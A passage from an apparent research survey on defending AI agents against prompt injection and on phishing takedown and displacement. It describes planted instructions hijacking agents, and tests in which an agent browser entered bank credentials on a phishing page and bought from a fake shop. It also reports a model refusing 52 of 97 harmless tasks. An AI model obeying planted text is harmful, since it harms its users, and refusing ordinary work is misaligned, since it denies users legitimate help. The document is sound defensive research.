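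Some rules concern the order of actions, so checking each action separately can miss violations. For example, a company might require staff approval before its security agent disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that examines every path through a CaMeL plan before the agent uses any tool. If a path skips the approval, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it treats loops in the plan cautiously.

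Isolation keeps outside content away from the part of the agent that makes decisions, without fixing the plan in advance. Ordinary agents keep everything they read in their working memory, so a planted instruction gets another chance to succeed at every later step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested undefended agents on four-step tasks and found that planted instructions succeeded 61% of the time when the agent read them at the first step, compared with 15% at the second.

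In AgentSys, the main agent sends a temporary worker to read each email or page, and the worker returns only values in a fixed format. The main agent can still change its plan based on those values. This separation alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%. The fixed format keeps out commands but not false values, such as a criminal's account number in place of the power company's.

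The operating system can apply limits beneath the agent. To open a file, start another program or contact another computer, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that monitors these requests and compares them with the user's task. Rewording a planted instruction doesn't change the request that reaches the kernel. When Argus finds a violation, it stops only the offending process and reports the violation to the agent, so the agent can finish the task another way.

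Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks across four models, ranging from 61.1% to 100%. It blocks less than one might expect of an operating-system limit because it can misjudge whether an action fits the user's task. A fixed ban on opening the user's password folder would hold whatever the model did, but someone has to choose the ban beforehand, and some tasks will need that folder. Neither approach would help much against the fake invoice, because following it requires no action outside the user's task.

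### Asking the user first

Developers can leave the hardest cases to the user by having the agent ask before it takes a risky action. Xiang and colleagues argue that some questions need a person's answer however good the model is. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent. They also describe a coding agent investigating a bug report that includes instructions to download and run a script to reproduce the problem. Running the script may be necessary for the task, or the script may steal passwords, a trick that also fools human programmers.

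Frequent questions defeat the purpose of having an agent. In the *AgentDyn* tests, agents stopped to ask for confirmation so often that Li and colleagues told them to complete every task without asking. The results therefore describe agents with this safeguard turned off. Xiang and colleagues suggest that agents ask most of their questions at the start and learn a user's preferences over time, as a new human assistant would.

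A confirmation prompt also protects only against the danger it describes. OpenAI warns, for example, that a link can pass ChatGPT's check for leaks of private data and still lead to an untrustworthy page. A request to approve a payment to "your electricity company" would be just as weak against a criminal who has copied the company's name and logo. A better prompt would show the full web address and state that the user has never paid this account before. Even then, the user would have to notice one wrong letter in the address, as with ordinary phishing.

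### The cost in usefulness

All these defences can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports CaMeL's original result on AgentDojo, a loss of seven percentage points. The table lists it alongside results for other defences, all measured without an attack. The models and tasks differ between tests, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

| Defence | Test | Tasks completed without it | With it | Source |
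|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | Web tasks, Llama 3.3 70B | 62.2% | 45.9% | *Meta-SecAlign* |
| Meta-SecAlign | Web tasks, Llama 3.3 70B | 62.2% | 59.5% | *Meta-SecAlign* |
| ProtectAI detector | *AgentDyn*, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | Li and colleagues |
| Tool Filter | *AgentDyn*, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Progent | *AgentDyn*, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | Li and colleagues |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% | *Prompt Injection 2.0* |
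| CaMeL | *AgentDyn*, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | Li and colleagues |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo | 63.5% | 64.4% | Wen and colleagues |

CaMeL's two results differ so much because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, while every task in *AgentDyn* does. An agent with a fixed plan was bound to do badly on *AgentDyn*. Neither result shows how often real users set tasks that require a change of plan, which a developer would need to know before choosing CaMeL.

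Planning ahead reduces performance less with better models. On a set of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss is still large when agents operate a screen, where Foerster and colleagues' version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes detailed permissions for tools.

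Training has a less visible drawback. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-mini to rank instructions, its scores in science and mathematics hardly changed. But the share of comparisons in which its answers beat an older OpenAI model's fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

A cautious model can also refuse ordinary work. In another of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, adapted from AgentDojo, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect the model associated the setting with attacks. If so, it might refuse less often in normal use.

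In the same test, GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction without CaMeL. The first camp could reasonably ask what a fixed plan adds for such a model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the result does not show general immunity, because the test used a limited set of attacks and stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed.

Meta-SecAlign had the best balance on *AgentDyn*, completing 55% of tasks while attacks succeeded 9% of the time. The Llama model it started from completed only 10%, so the training must have improved more than security, and comparing the two models cannot show how much the protection itself reduced task completion. Argus kept between 96.8% and 98.4% of its agents' usefulness, but let through about a quarter of attacks on average.

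Xiang and colleagues propose a compromise in which agents may change their plans but a second model has to approve each change. That model would see a structured summary of the change but not the web page behind it, so an attacker would have much less text to work with. They make the proposal in a position paper and report no measurements.

Developers can also vary the protection by task. Paying a known electricity company takes three predictable steps, so a fixed plan hardly limits the agent. Finding and signing up with a cheaper supplier requires the agent to read unfamiliar sites, follow their instructions and pay a company the user has never dealt with, so a fixed plan would probably fail.

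## How long phishing sites stay up and how much harm comes first

An agent that has to pay a company its user has never dealt with is safer if someone has already taken down the fake versions of that company's site. How much removal helps depends on how long phishing sites stay up and how many people give away their passwords or money before the sites are removed. Published estimates of how long a phishing site stays reachable range from about an hour to more than eleven days, mostly because researchers timed different things.

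### The 2007 baseline

In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) tracked phishing sites for eight weeks. They took the addresses from PhishTank, where volunteers report and check suspected phishing pages, and used software to load each page twice an hour. They counted a site as removed once its page had vanished or changed. After merging duplicate reports and excluding one large gang's sites, they had 1,695 ordinary sites that were still up at the first check. These sites stayed up for a mean of 62 hours and a median of 20 hours after being reported. Many other sites were gone before the first check, so the figures for all reported sites would be lower.

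The researchers also estimated how many victims each site had. Visitor statistics published by some of the hacked servers gave usable daily figures for 20 phishing sites. On average, 21 people submitted a site's form on the day it was reported, and another 15 did so the next day. To estimate how many submissions were real, the researchers read 414 responses that criminals had left exposed on their sites. About half were obvious fakes, with names such as "Die Spammer". Halving the two-day total of 36 suggests that a site removed within a day of the report has about 18 victims, and each further day adds about 8.

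For a site that stays up for *t* hours, where *t* is at least 24, the estimate is:

victims = 18 + 8 × (*t* − 24) / 24

A phishing site that stays up for 62 hours gets the details of about 31 people. Removing it at 24 hours would spare 13 of them, but the other 18 would already have given up their details. Moore and Clayton concluded that removal reduces the damage but is too slow to be the only defence. They estimated that ordinary bank phishing sites cause losses of about $160 million a year, using an outside estimate of $572 per victim.

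These numbers are rough because they come from 20 sites whose traffic varied widely. One site drew more than 500 responses in a day, but the researchers left it out of the average because of missing data. The count also begins on the day of the report, so it misses anyone who visited before that day.

### Why the mean and the median tell different stories

The median lifetime describes the typical phishing site well, but it is a poor guide to harm because a few long-lived sites can account for many of the victims. In a hypothetical group of ten sites, nine stay up for 20 hours each, and the tenth stays up for 440 hours, or about 18 days, because its host ignores complaints. The median lifetime is 20 hours and the mean is 62, much as in the 2007 data. By Moore and Clayton's estimate, the nine short-lived sites take 18 victims each, or 162 in total, and the tenth takes about 157, almost half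 of all the victims.

Removing that site after 24 hours would spare about 139 people, more than 40% of all victims. Removing the other nine twice as fast would also spare some people, but the estimate doesn't show how many, because it doesn't divide the first day into shorter periods.

The real lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Moore and Clayton found that the logarithms have mean μ = 3.01 and standard deviation σ = 1.47, which gives a median lifetime of about 20 hours (e^μ) and a mean of about 60 hours (e^(μ + σ²/2)). They suggest that lifetimes take this shape because removal depends on several separate conditions, such as whether someone detects the site, whether the host is used to removal requests, and whether the bank has a working relationship with the local police.

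Defenders can influence how long phishing pages stay up. Half of the phishing pages on Yahoo's free hosting service were gone within 7 hours, compared with 38 hours on the Russian service by.ru. When phishing pages first appeared on the Italian host alice.it in April 2007, the company removed none of them until early May, but it acted much faster after that. Average lifetimes also varied by the bank being impersonated, from about 12 hours to more than four days, although some of that gap may reflect where criminals chose to host the pages.

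Criminals can also make phishing sites last longer. The rock-phish gang, which the researchers analysed separately, spread its sites over a pool of hijacked machines, so a site kept working when a host cleaned up one machine. The gang's domains lasted a mean of 95 hours. A later version of the scheme, which switched machines every few minutes or hours, kept domains up for a mean of 196 hours.

### What recent studies timed

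The closest modern equivalent, *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), tracked 286,237 phishing URLs from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's shared list. Software revisited each page every 30 minutes and stopped after three failures in a row. The pages lasted a mean of 54 hours, close to the 2007 figure, but the median had fallen to 5.46 hours. Part of that fall may come from a difference in counting, since Moore and Clayton merged duplicate reports of the same site, while Lee and colleagues counted every URL.

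A short lifetime is also weak evidence of a fast takedown, because criminals sometimes delete their own pages. Fake US Postal Service pages had a median lifetime of 1.76 hours, compared with 8.68 hours for fake Facebook pages. Lee and colleagues suspect that criminals who imitate delivery companies plan short, aggressive campaigns, which would mean the postal pages disappear quickly because the criminals have finished with them.

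At the other extreme, a Microsoft-themed page stayed up for 38 days. Pages whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, while those that changed once lasted about two hours. The researchers think changing a page's appearance helps it evade detection. Pages that stay up longer may also change more because they have more time to do so.

Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, timed domains instead of pages, studying 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months. They counted a domain as ended when it left the zone, the registry's list of working names. On average, domains left the zone 11.5 days after first appearing on a blocklist. Domains that imitated a brand's name with a small change, like the misspelled power company address in the billing example, lasted 23 days.

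*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study for ICANN, found much faster action. It measured the time between a phishing page's appearance on a blocklist and the suspension of its domain. The researchers reported 768 of the domains to 22 registrars to see whether a complaint would speed up suspension. The reported domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes and the unreported ones for 61, so the complaints made no visible difference. The researchers suggest that many registrars already subscribe to the blocklists, or that other people were complaining at the same time. Three registrars had median times of a few minutes, while another took nearly four and a half hours.

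Interisle (2026), a consultancy that studies domain-name abuse, found that companies often take no action. Of the blocklisted domains it examined, 7.2% had left the zone under .loan, 9% under .gift and 16.3% under .pink. Interisle also identified about 41,000 domains that the same criminals appeared to have registered but that were not on any blocklist. All of them were still in the zone.

| Study | What it followed | Start | End | Result |
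|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | 1,695 sites, with duplicates merged | Report to PhishTank | Page gone or changed | Mean 62 hours, median 20 |
| Lee and colleagues | 286,237 page addresses | Listing by the Anti-Phishing Working Group | Three failed visits in a row | Mean 54 hours, median 5.46 |
| Lim and colleagues | 690,502 domains | First blocklist entry | Domain leaves the zone | Mean 11.5 days |
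| Nosyk and colleagues | Domains bought for phishing and suspended within a month | Blocklist entry | Domain suspended | Mean of about an hour |
| Interisle | Blocklisted domains under three endings | Not timed | Domain leaves the zone | 7% to 16% had left |

The results for .loan and the ICANN study can both be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other. Nosyk and colleagues included only domains that a registrar or registry had suspended within a month, to exclude compromised sites, whose domains should stay up. But this also excluded every criminal's domain that nobody suspended. If registrars suspended 10 domains out of 100 after an hour and ignored the other 90, this method would give an average of one hour, while Interisle's would give a removal rate of 10%.

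Interisle's rates do not describe phishing in general either. It chose .loan and .pink because they had grown suspiciously fast, and one criminal network, FUNNULL, had registered most of the abusive names there. It picked .gift at random from a list of small endings with no history of abuse. The blocklists it used also cover malware and investment scams, which registrars may treat differently from phishing. Registrars had suspended a batch of 86 .loan domains used for phishing messages about road tolls, but only 34 of 442 .pink domains used to steal Telegram accounts had been suspended after several months.

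The fake billing page alone could produce nearly all of these answers. Suppose the criminal emails the link at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the page reaches the Anti-Phishing Working Group's list at 3 p.m. The host deletes the page at 8.30 p.m., but the registrar does nothing and the domain expires months later. Lee and colleagues would record a lifetime of five and a half hours, and Lim and colleagues one of several months. Nosyk and colleagues would leave the domain out, and Interisle would count it as not removed. The criminal could have collected passwords for eleven and a half hours.

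That last figure matters most to victims, and it includes the six hours before the page reached the list. In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, Moore, Clayton and Stern tried to measure this earlier period by matching 396 ordinary phishing sites from September 2008 with an archive of spam. Counting from the first known email instead of the first report raised the mean lifetime from 52 hours to 134. For about a fifth of the sites, spam had gone out more than a day before anyone detected the site.

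Lee and colleagues believe the period before a phishing site is blocklisted is now very short. Lim and colleagues found a median of 16.3 days between a malicious domain's registration and its first appearance on a blocklist, but this can't settle the question because a criminal may hold a domain for weeks before using it. Interisle notes that some do so deliberately, because blocklist operators trust new domains less.

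### When victims arrive

Even a fast removal can come too late if most victims visit in the first few hours. In *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Oest and colleagues found that the average campaign lasted about 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. This figure may not hold for other campaigns because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the study covered only phishing pages that targeted PayPal's customers and loaded material such as logos from PayPal's own servers.

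Lim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that 75% of victims may reach a phishing page before it appears on blocklists. If so, even a blocklist that stopped every visit after listing a page would protect at most a quarter of victims.

In the older data, more harm came late. Moore and Clayton found that many sites kept collecting details at a fairly steady rate until someone removed them. A fake PayPal page on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority drew victims for a month and a half. Moore and colleagues later found that criminals keep advertising pages that survive. Among ordinary sites still up after a week, 35% were advertised in new spam before they were removed. They concluded that long-lived sites continue to do harm and are worth taking down.

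Both patterns can exist at once, since most campaigns are short and a few last for weeks. The number of sites is a poor guide to the harm. In the 2008 data, gangs that rotated their sites through hijacked machines ran only 3% of the attacks but sent 68% of the spam. They sent 85% of it on the first day of a campaign, compared with 53% for ordinary attacks, so removal had less time to work.

Blocklists are meant to protect visitors during this period, but Google's is often too slow. Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five of the pages Lee and colleagues followed. It took a median of 5.8 hours to list the ones it flagged, slightly longer than the median page survived. The mean delay was 4.5 days, and about 84% of the listings came after the page was gone. The pages that were still up when listed stayed up for another week on average, so the listings still protected people from the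 most persistent sites.

Some of these delays come from redirection. Criminals often send a harmless-looking address that forwards visitors to the phishing page. Google took an average of 131 hours to list such addresses, compared with 68 hours for direct ones. Another cause is that blocklists share data poorly. Google is not a member of the Anti-Phishing Working Group and did not have its data. Lim and colleagues found that four other blocklists typically added a domain two to four days after the Working Group did, and one took a median of more than two years.

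### When the visitor is an agent

People don't read every email as soon as it arrives. Moore and Clayton thought some of the later victims might have been users catching up on their inboxes. This delay gives defenders time to take a phishing site down, but an agent that watches an inbox removes the delay.

Suppose a criminal sends the fake electricity bill to 1,000 people at 9:00 a.m., and the registrar suspends the domain an hour later. If the recipients read their email at various times during the day, most will find a dead link. If each of them has an agent that checks for new email every five minutes and follows links, every agent will have visited the page by 9:05, so a suspension as fast as the ones in the ICANN study would protect none of them.

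This is the worst case for removal because the criminal sends everything at once. When a campaign is spread out, removing the page can protect agents that receive later messages. In the 2008 data, 47% of the spam for ordinary phishing sites went out after the first day, so if campaigns still followed that pattern, removal 24 hours after the first message would protect the agents that received that spam. For the gangs with rotating machines, the share would be only 15%. Spam volume is an imperfect measure of the number of victims, and criminals now also use text messages and adverts.

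Agents also find fake sites through search results, as with the fake Aldi shop. An agent looking for a cheap electricity supplier could reach such a page on any day it is up, so the agent's speed makes little difference. In these cases, removing the page still protects every later visitor.

The speed of agents therefore weakens the case for takedown most in email phishing, where criminals choose when to make contact. It also makes checks before registration more valuable, because they happen before any agent can reach the site.

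### Do blocklists protect agents?

A blocklist helps an agent only if the agent's software checks it and the phishing address is already on it. We can learn little about either condition from laboratory tests such as those by Ahmed and colleagues, because their phishing pages run on a local simulator. *LoginTrap* (2026) added a forged login button to copies of real web pages and counted how often agents clicked it, but these pages were also local, so no public blocklist could have included them.

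Security companies have run tests on live phishing pages, mostly in 2025. Guardio's *Scamlexity* tested Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. The researchers sent an email that claimed to be from the bank Wells Fargo but came from a ProtonMail address and linked to a real phishing page. According to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*, Comet opened the link without a warning and entered a bank username and password. Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* adds that Comet first asked the user for the login details. This gave the user a chance to stop, but Comet had raised no concerns about the page.

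Guardio also built a fake Walmart shop and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet completed the purchase with the user's saved card. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* reports that in other runs, Comet refused or stopped at the checkout and asked the user to finish. A few runs on one product are not enough to estimate how often this failure happens.

Moonlock reports that Guardio observed Comet loading a page that Google's Safe Browsing blocklist should have stopped, even though Safe Browsing was active in the browser. Guardio did not explain why. If the finding is typical, a developer cannot assume that an agent has the browser's protection just because it runs inside the browser.

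LayerX, which sells browser security, compared several browsers on a larger set of malicious pages. NHIMG's *AI browsers expose a new phishing control gap for enterprises* reports that Comet and a similar browser, Genspark, each blocked 7% of them, compared with 54% for Microsoft Edge. In October 2025, LayerX tested Atlas, OpenAI's browser, on 103 live phishing samples. The blog AI Shield Daily (2026) reports that Atlas stopped 6 of them (about 6%), while Chrome stopped about 47%.

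| Browser | Phishing pages blocked in LayerX's tests |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 54% |
| Google Chrome | 47% |
| Comet | 7% |
| Genspark | 7% |
| Atlas | 6% |

These figures cover only the browsers' filters, not the judgement of the agents inside them. An agent might still refuse to type a password into a page that the filter had let through, but a weak filter leaves the agent more phishing pages to recognise by itself. On the 103 samples, that would have been about 55 pages in Chrome and 97 in Atlas. Newer versions may do better, since all of these products have had a year or more of updates.

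Much of this gap looks easy to close. LayerX says ordinary browsers check lists of known bad sites and look for warning signs such as a missing security certificate, but Comet and Genspark had mostly not built in these checks. Guardio similarly recommends that agents check an address's reputation and look for look-alike domains when deciding what to do, according to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*. An agent with Edge's filter would avoid about half of the pages in LayerX's sample before having to judge them itself.

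Better lookups won't help with a page that is ten minutes old and isn't on any list. For such a page, the agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on an earlier victim's report, such as the company's official web address, which it may not have if the company is new to the user.

An agent could also hold an unfamiliar payment link until the next day before opening it. More than half of the pages that Lee and colleagues followed were gone within six hours of being listed, so a phishing page would often no longer exist by then. Blocklists would also have had more time to add the pages that survived. A day's delay is usually fine for an electricity bill, but it would not work for a login link that expires in ten minutes.

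## Whether takedown reduces attacks or moves them

After a host removes a fake billing page, the criminal may have a new one online within the hour. Criminologists call this displacement, when attackers move to other places, targets or methods after someone acts against them. Critics often treat displacement as proof that takedown achieves nothing. Supporters reply that some attackers don't move and that the others have to spend time or money to move. Researchers have followed several large interventions closely enough for at least a rough test of both claims.

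### How attackers move, and how to tell

The criminal who loses the billing page could put the same page on a new domain (displacement by place), imitate the water company instead (displacement by target), or post instructions for AI assistants on the power company's genuine site (displacement by method). Hutchings and colleagues also count it as displacement when another criminal takes over the business or the same criminal turns to a different kind of crime.

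Whether researchers notice a move depends on what they count. A registry that counts only phishing domains under its own domain ending could record any of these moves as a success. A count of pages imitating the power company would include the new domain but not the fake water company. A count of all phishing sites would include both but not the planted comment.

To tell displacement from a real reduction, a study has to measure attacks both where the takedown happened and where attackers might go next. It also has to estimate how many attacks would have happened without the takedown, because attacks rise and fall for other reasons. It has to run long enough for attackers to use up any spare domains. Ideally, it would also measure victims' losses.

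Displacement can also be partial. Let *R* be the number of attacks a measure removes in one place, and *A* the number of extra attacks it causes elsewhere. The displacement rate is *D* = *A* / *R*, and the net reduction is *R*(1 − *D*). If registrars remove 100 fake sites a month and criminals respond by opening 80 extra ones elsewhere, *D* is 0.8 and there are 20 fewer sites. If *D* is above 1, the measure has increased the total number of attacks.

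### What takedown workers see

In their 22 interviews with takedown workers, Hutchings and colleagues also asked what criminals do after a removal. One takedown company estimated that 10% to 15% of phishing sites return to the same place within a week, which can happen when nobody fixes the weakness that let the criminal in. One host restores customers' sites only after they fix the weakness, and it rarely sees the same break-in again.

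After a takedown, criminals much more often move elsewhere than stop. Replacement phishing sites appear within minutes or hours, and one interviewee said criminals usually automate the process. Two takedown companies saw criminals switch to another brand or another scam after losing enough sites. Some criminals move to hosts that respond slowly to complaints, so a takedown can lead to a replacement that stays up longer than the original. One police officer suggested judging takedowns by whether malicious sites leave UK providers, but by that measure a site that moved abroad would count as a success.

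New methods are rarer. Interviewees' estimates of how often they saw them ranged from less than 5% to 25%. One method is a link that shows the fraudulent page only on the first visit, so an investigator who opens it later finds nothing. A takedown company said such sites were hard to remove but of little use to criminals, which may be why it seldom saw them. The company also thought that if criminals were learning to use new techniques because of takedowns, they were learning very slowly.

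These figures are estimates by people who do takedowns for a living, and the 10% to 15% figure comes from a single company. The organisations also count differently. Some treat every web address as a separate site, and some count a new takedown when a site reappears.

Interviewees are also much more likely to notice the criminals who come back than the ones who quit. A new site that appears an hour after a removal isn't necessarily a replacement, because the criminal may have planned to open it anyway. Both problems make displacement look more complete than it is.

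### When cheap domains disappear

For much of 2007 and 2008, the Chinese registry sold .cn domain names for one yuan, or about 15 US cents, and spammers used them as throwaway addresses to get around blocklists. In December 2009 the registry began requiring paper documents and restricted registrations by individuals, and the lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) tracked how the spammers responded.

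New spam registrations under .cn almost disappeared within days. By mid-January, spammers were registering names under .ru, the Russian ending, at about the rate they had once registered .cn names. The spam itself took longer to change because spammers had a stock of .cn names that lasted six weeks. They then switched to .ru within a week. The total volume of spam did not change.

The delay shows how easily a short study could go wrong. In late December, a study would have found a great success if it measured only .cn registrations and no effect if it measured only spam. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reports that by August a third of the unique domains one security company saw in spam ended in .ru.

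According to CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations*, the rate of abuse under .cn dropped sharply, as the Chinese registry had intended, but the registry also lost much of its business. The price and the paperwork changed at about the same time, so the data cannot show which drove the spammers away.

Liu and colleagues also studied a more selective measure. In September 2010 the US registrar eNom agreed to act against illegal online pharmacies identified by LegitScript, a company that checks such businesses. The researchers followed 1,223 eNom domains that spammers had used to advertise pharmacies:

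| What happened to the domain | Share |
|---|---|
| eNom disabled it | 67% |
| It was still active | 16% |
| Its owner moved it to another registrar | 12% |
| It had disappeared from the registry's list of working names | 5% |

Few of these domains moved, so spammers lost most of what they had invested in them. One pharmacy network owned 100 of the 151 that did move and transferred them all within three days. But eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the researchers' spam data, and spammers could buy new ones from other registrars.

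eNom also acted late. It disabled most of the domains on 22 December, at least seven weeks after they had appeared in the spam the researchers collected. Earlier research on one large spam operation had found that its domains stayed in use for less than six days on average. Spammers lose little when a registrar disables a domain they have finished with.

### Phishing after Freenom

Freenom gave away domain names under five country-code endings, including .tk (Tokelau) and .ml (Mali). Meta sued it in December 2022 for ignoring complaints about phishing, and refiled the case in March 2023. CircleID's *Freenom Halts Domain Name Registrations After Meta Lawsuit* (2023) reports that Freenom stopped accepting new registrations within days of being sued.

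The security news site Krebs on Security (2023) reports that Freenom's share of reported phishing domains fell from over 60% in November 2022 to under 15% the following spring, apparently counting only national endings. *Number of new country code phishing domains dropped significantly thanks to Meta* (gHacks, 2023) reports that new phishing domains under these endings fell from a monthly peak of 72,000 to just over 12,000 in April. Most of that drop had happened by February, before the reported halt in March, so the halt cannot explain all of it.

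Criminals found other places to put their pages. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) reports that the number of phishing domains held roughly steady at just over 1.1 million, with 42% now under newer generic endings, where names are often cheap. The number of phishing sites on services that let customers open a site under the service's own domain rose by 51% to more than 450,000. A study that counted only newly bought domains would have missed this increase.

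A steady total suggests that displacement was nearly complete. But phishing had been growing for years before Freenom stopped, so a year without growth in domains might mean that the closure prevented some attacks, or only that criminals had switched to free subdomains. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to estimate how much phishing there would have been if Freenom had stayed open.

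Any pause was short. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) found that phishing domains rose by 38% to over 1.5 million, the highest number on record. In 2023, Dave Piscitello of Interisle had predicted something like this, telling Krebs on Security that suing a registrar was like a "standing eight count" in boxing, a brief interruption before the fight goes on. New phishing domains at another registrar, Namecheap, had also fallen by more than half in the quarter after it settled a lawsuit with Meta, but this had little effect on the overall number.

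Attackers can still choose from many registrars. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, examined about 1.36 million domains that attackers appeared to have created, first detected between January and May 2026. Four registrars had sold more than 36% of them. If those four became much stricter, they would disrupt a large part of the market, but the attackers were already using more than 4,400 other registrars.

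### FUNNULL after the sanctions

Attackers don't have to move if companies keep selling to them. FUNNULL, the criminal network behind many of the .loan and .pink domains, provides hosting and domain names to other criminals. The FBI has linked it to most of the fake cryptocurrency investment sites that victims report to the bureau. US victims of these sites have reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

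On 29 May 2025 the US government imposed sanctions that barred American companies from doing business with FUNNULL, and the FBI released a list of more than 332,000 domains it had found on the network's systems. Interisle found that FUNNULL then registered thousands more .loan domains, including large batches at US registrars.

This is better evidence of weak enforcement than of criminals always finding a way around a ban. FUNNULL kept buying from some of its US suppliers after the sanctions, so the case doesn't show how it would respond to losing them. The registrars may not have known that FUNNULL was the customer, since the public evidence doesn't show what names or payment details it gave them.

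FUNNULL had also made itself hard to recognise long before the sanctions. In September 2024 it bought the domains 00035.pink to 00043.pink from one registrar, and later that month it split its purchase of 00044.pink to 00099.pink across three registrars. Someone looking at all .pink domains could see an almost unbroken run of numbers, but each registrar saw only its own sales.

This also makes displacement harder to measure. Only 56.6% of the domains on the FBI's list ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitors. If criminals respond to a takedown by moving to domains that blocklists miss, a study based on blocklists will show a reduction that did not happen. Meta and several blocklist providers sponsored Interisle's research, though Interisle says they did not influence its findings.

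### Police action against DDoS-for-hire sites

The best measurements of displacement come from another online crime, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send traffic to a website or home connection until it stops working. Services such as VDOS sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, often for a few dollars a month. Many attacks bounce traffic off badly configured machines, so researchers set up decoys that look like those machines and count the attacks that try to use them. The count doesn't depend on which service sold the attack, so researchers can use it to tell whether customers have switched to another service after a takedown.

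In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 such services. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied traffic at two internet providers and a large exchange where networks connect. Traffic sent to the badly configured machines fell immediately, but neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of attacks changed significantly. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) used decoys and the services' own published totals, and found a reduction that lasted a few weeks.

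Police in the US, UK and Netherlands tried again on a larger scale. In December 2022 they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 services, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 they seized another 13 domains. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in several ways in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose which services to target.

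The first wave was a partial success in terms of the number of sites. Twenty-five of the 48 services came back, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 did not. All 11 services taken down in the second wave came back. Nine had already come back once before, and their operators had become quicker at setting up new domains.

Visitor numbers fell much further. The sites that returned after the first wave had 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, even though most had kept nearly the same name. Those that returned after the second wave had hardly any visitors.

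But customers could buy attacks from other services, so the researchers also compared weekly attack totals from four sources. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of the takedown from long-term trends and seasonal changes. The model gives each intervention a coefficient *β*, and the estimated fall in attacks is 1 − e^*β*. For the Cambridge decoys, *β* was −0.499, an estimated fall of 39%. The table shows the falls calculated from the published coefficients for the first wave.

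| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | After | Estimated fall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge's decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot, another set of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| Alerts from NETSCOUT's customers, for the type of attack these services usually sell | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| The services' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

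The first wave of takedowns reduced attacks, but by an uncertain amount and for about six weeks at most. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the data. The first-wave figures may be too high, because attacks often fall around Christmas. In two of the four sources, attacks had also fallen significantly the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown.

Vu and colleagues also observed some of the displacement as it happened. The police redirected the seized domains to a warning page, and about a quarter of the IP addresses that reached it had been used to try more than one seized service. The largest surviving services grew no faster than before. Small new services accounted for the recovery in attacks, whereas after the 2018 takedown a large survivor had taken over much of the market.

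Some operators quit, as police wanted. Several services closed voluntarily a few weeks before the first wave of takedowns, and one operator who lost a site offered its source code for sale. Attacks didn't stay lower for long, because other sellers replaced those who quit.

UK police had more lasting success by warning customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, they spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for these services that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, which helps rule out a worldwide slowdown as the cause. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

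### Does displacement make takedown useless?

If displacement were always complete and immediate, a takedown would protect visitors to one page while the criminal found just as many victims through another. The .cn case comes closest to this. In the DDoS case, displacement was incomplete for about six weeks, and then attacks returned to their earlier level. The figures after Freenom fit either almost complete displacement or a brief reduction. None of these cases suggests that removing sites or domains permanently lowers the total number of attacks.

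Taking down a criminal's pages can prevent some harm even if the criminal replaces every one, because each replacement takes time. If the criminal runs one page at a time, each page stays up for *u* hours and a replacement takes *g* hours, then the criminal has a page online for *u* / (*u* + *g*) of the time. With a one-hour gap, that is 95% if pages last 20 hours and 83% if hosts remove them after 5. The benefit shrinks if the criminal prepares the next page in advance or runs several at once.

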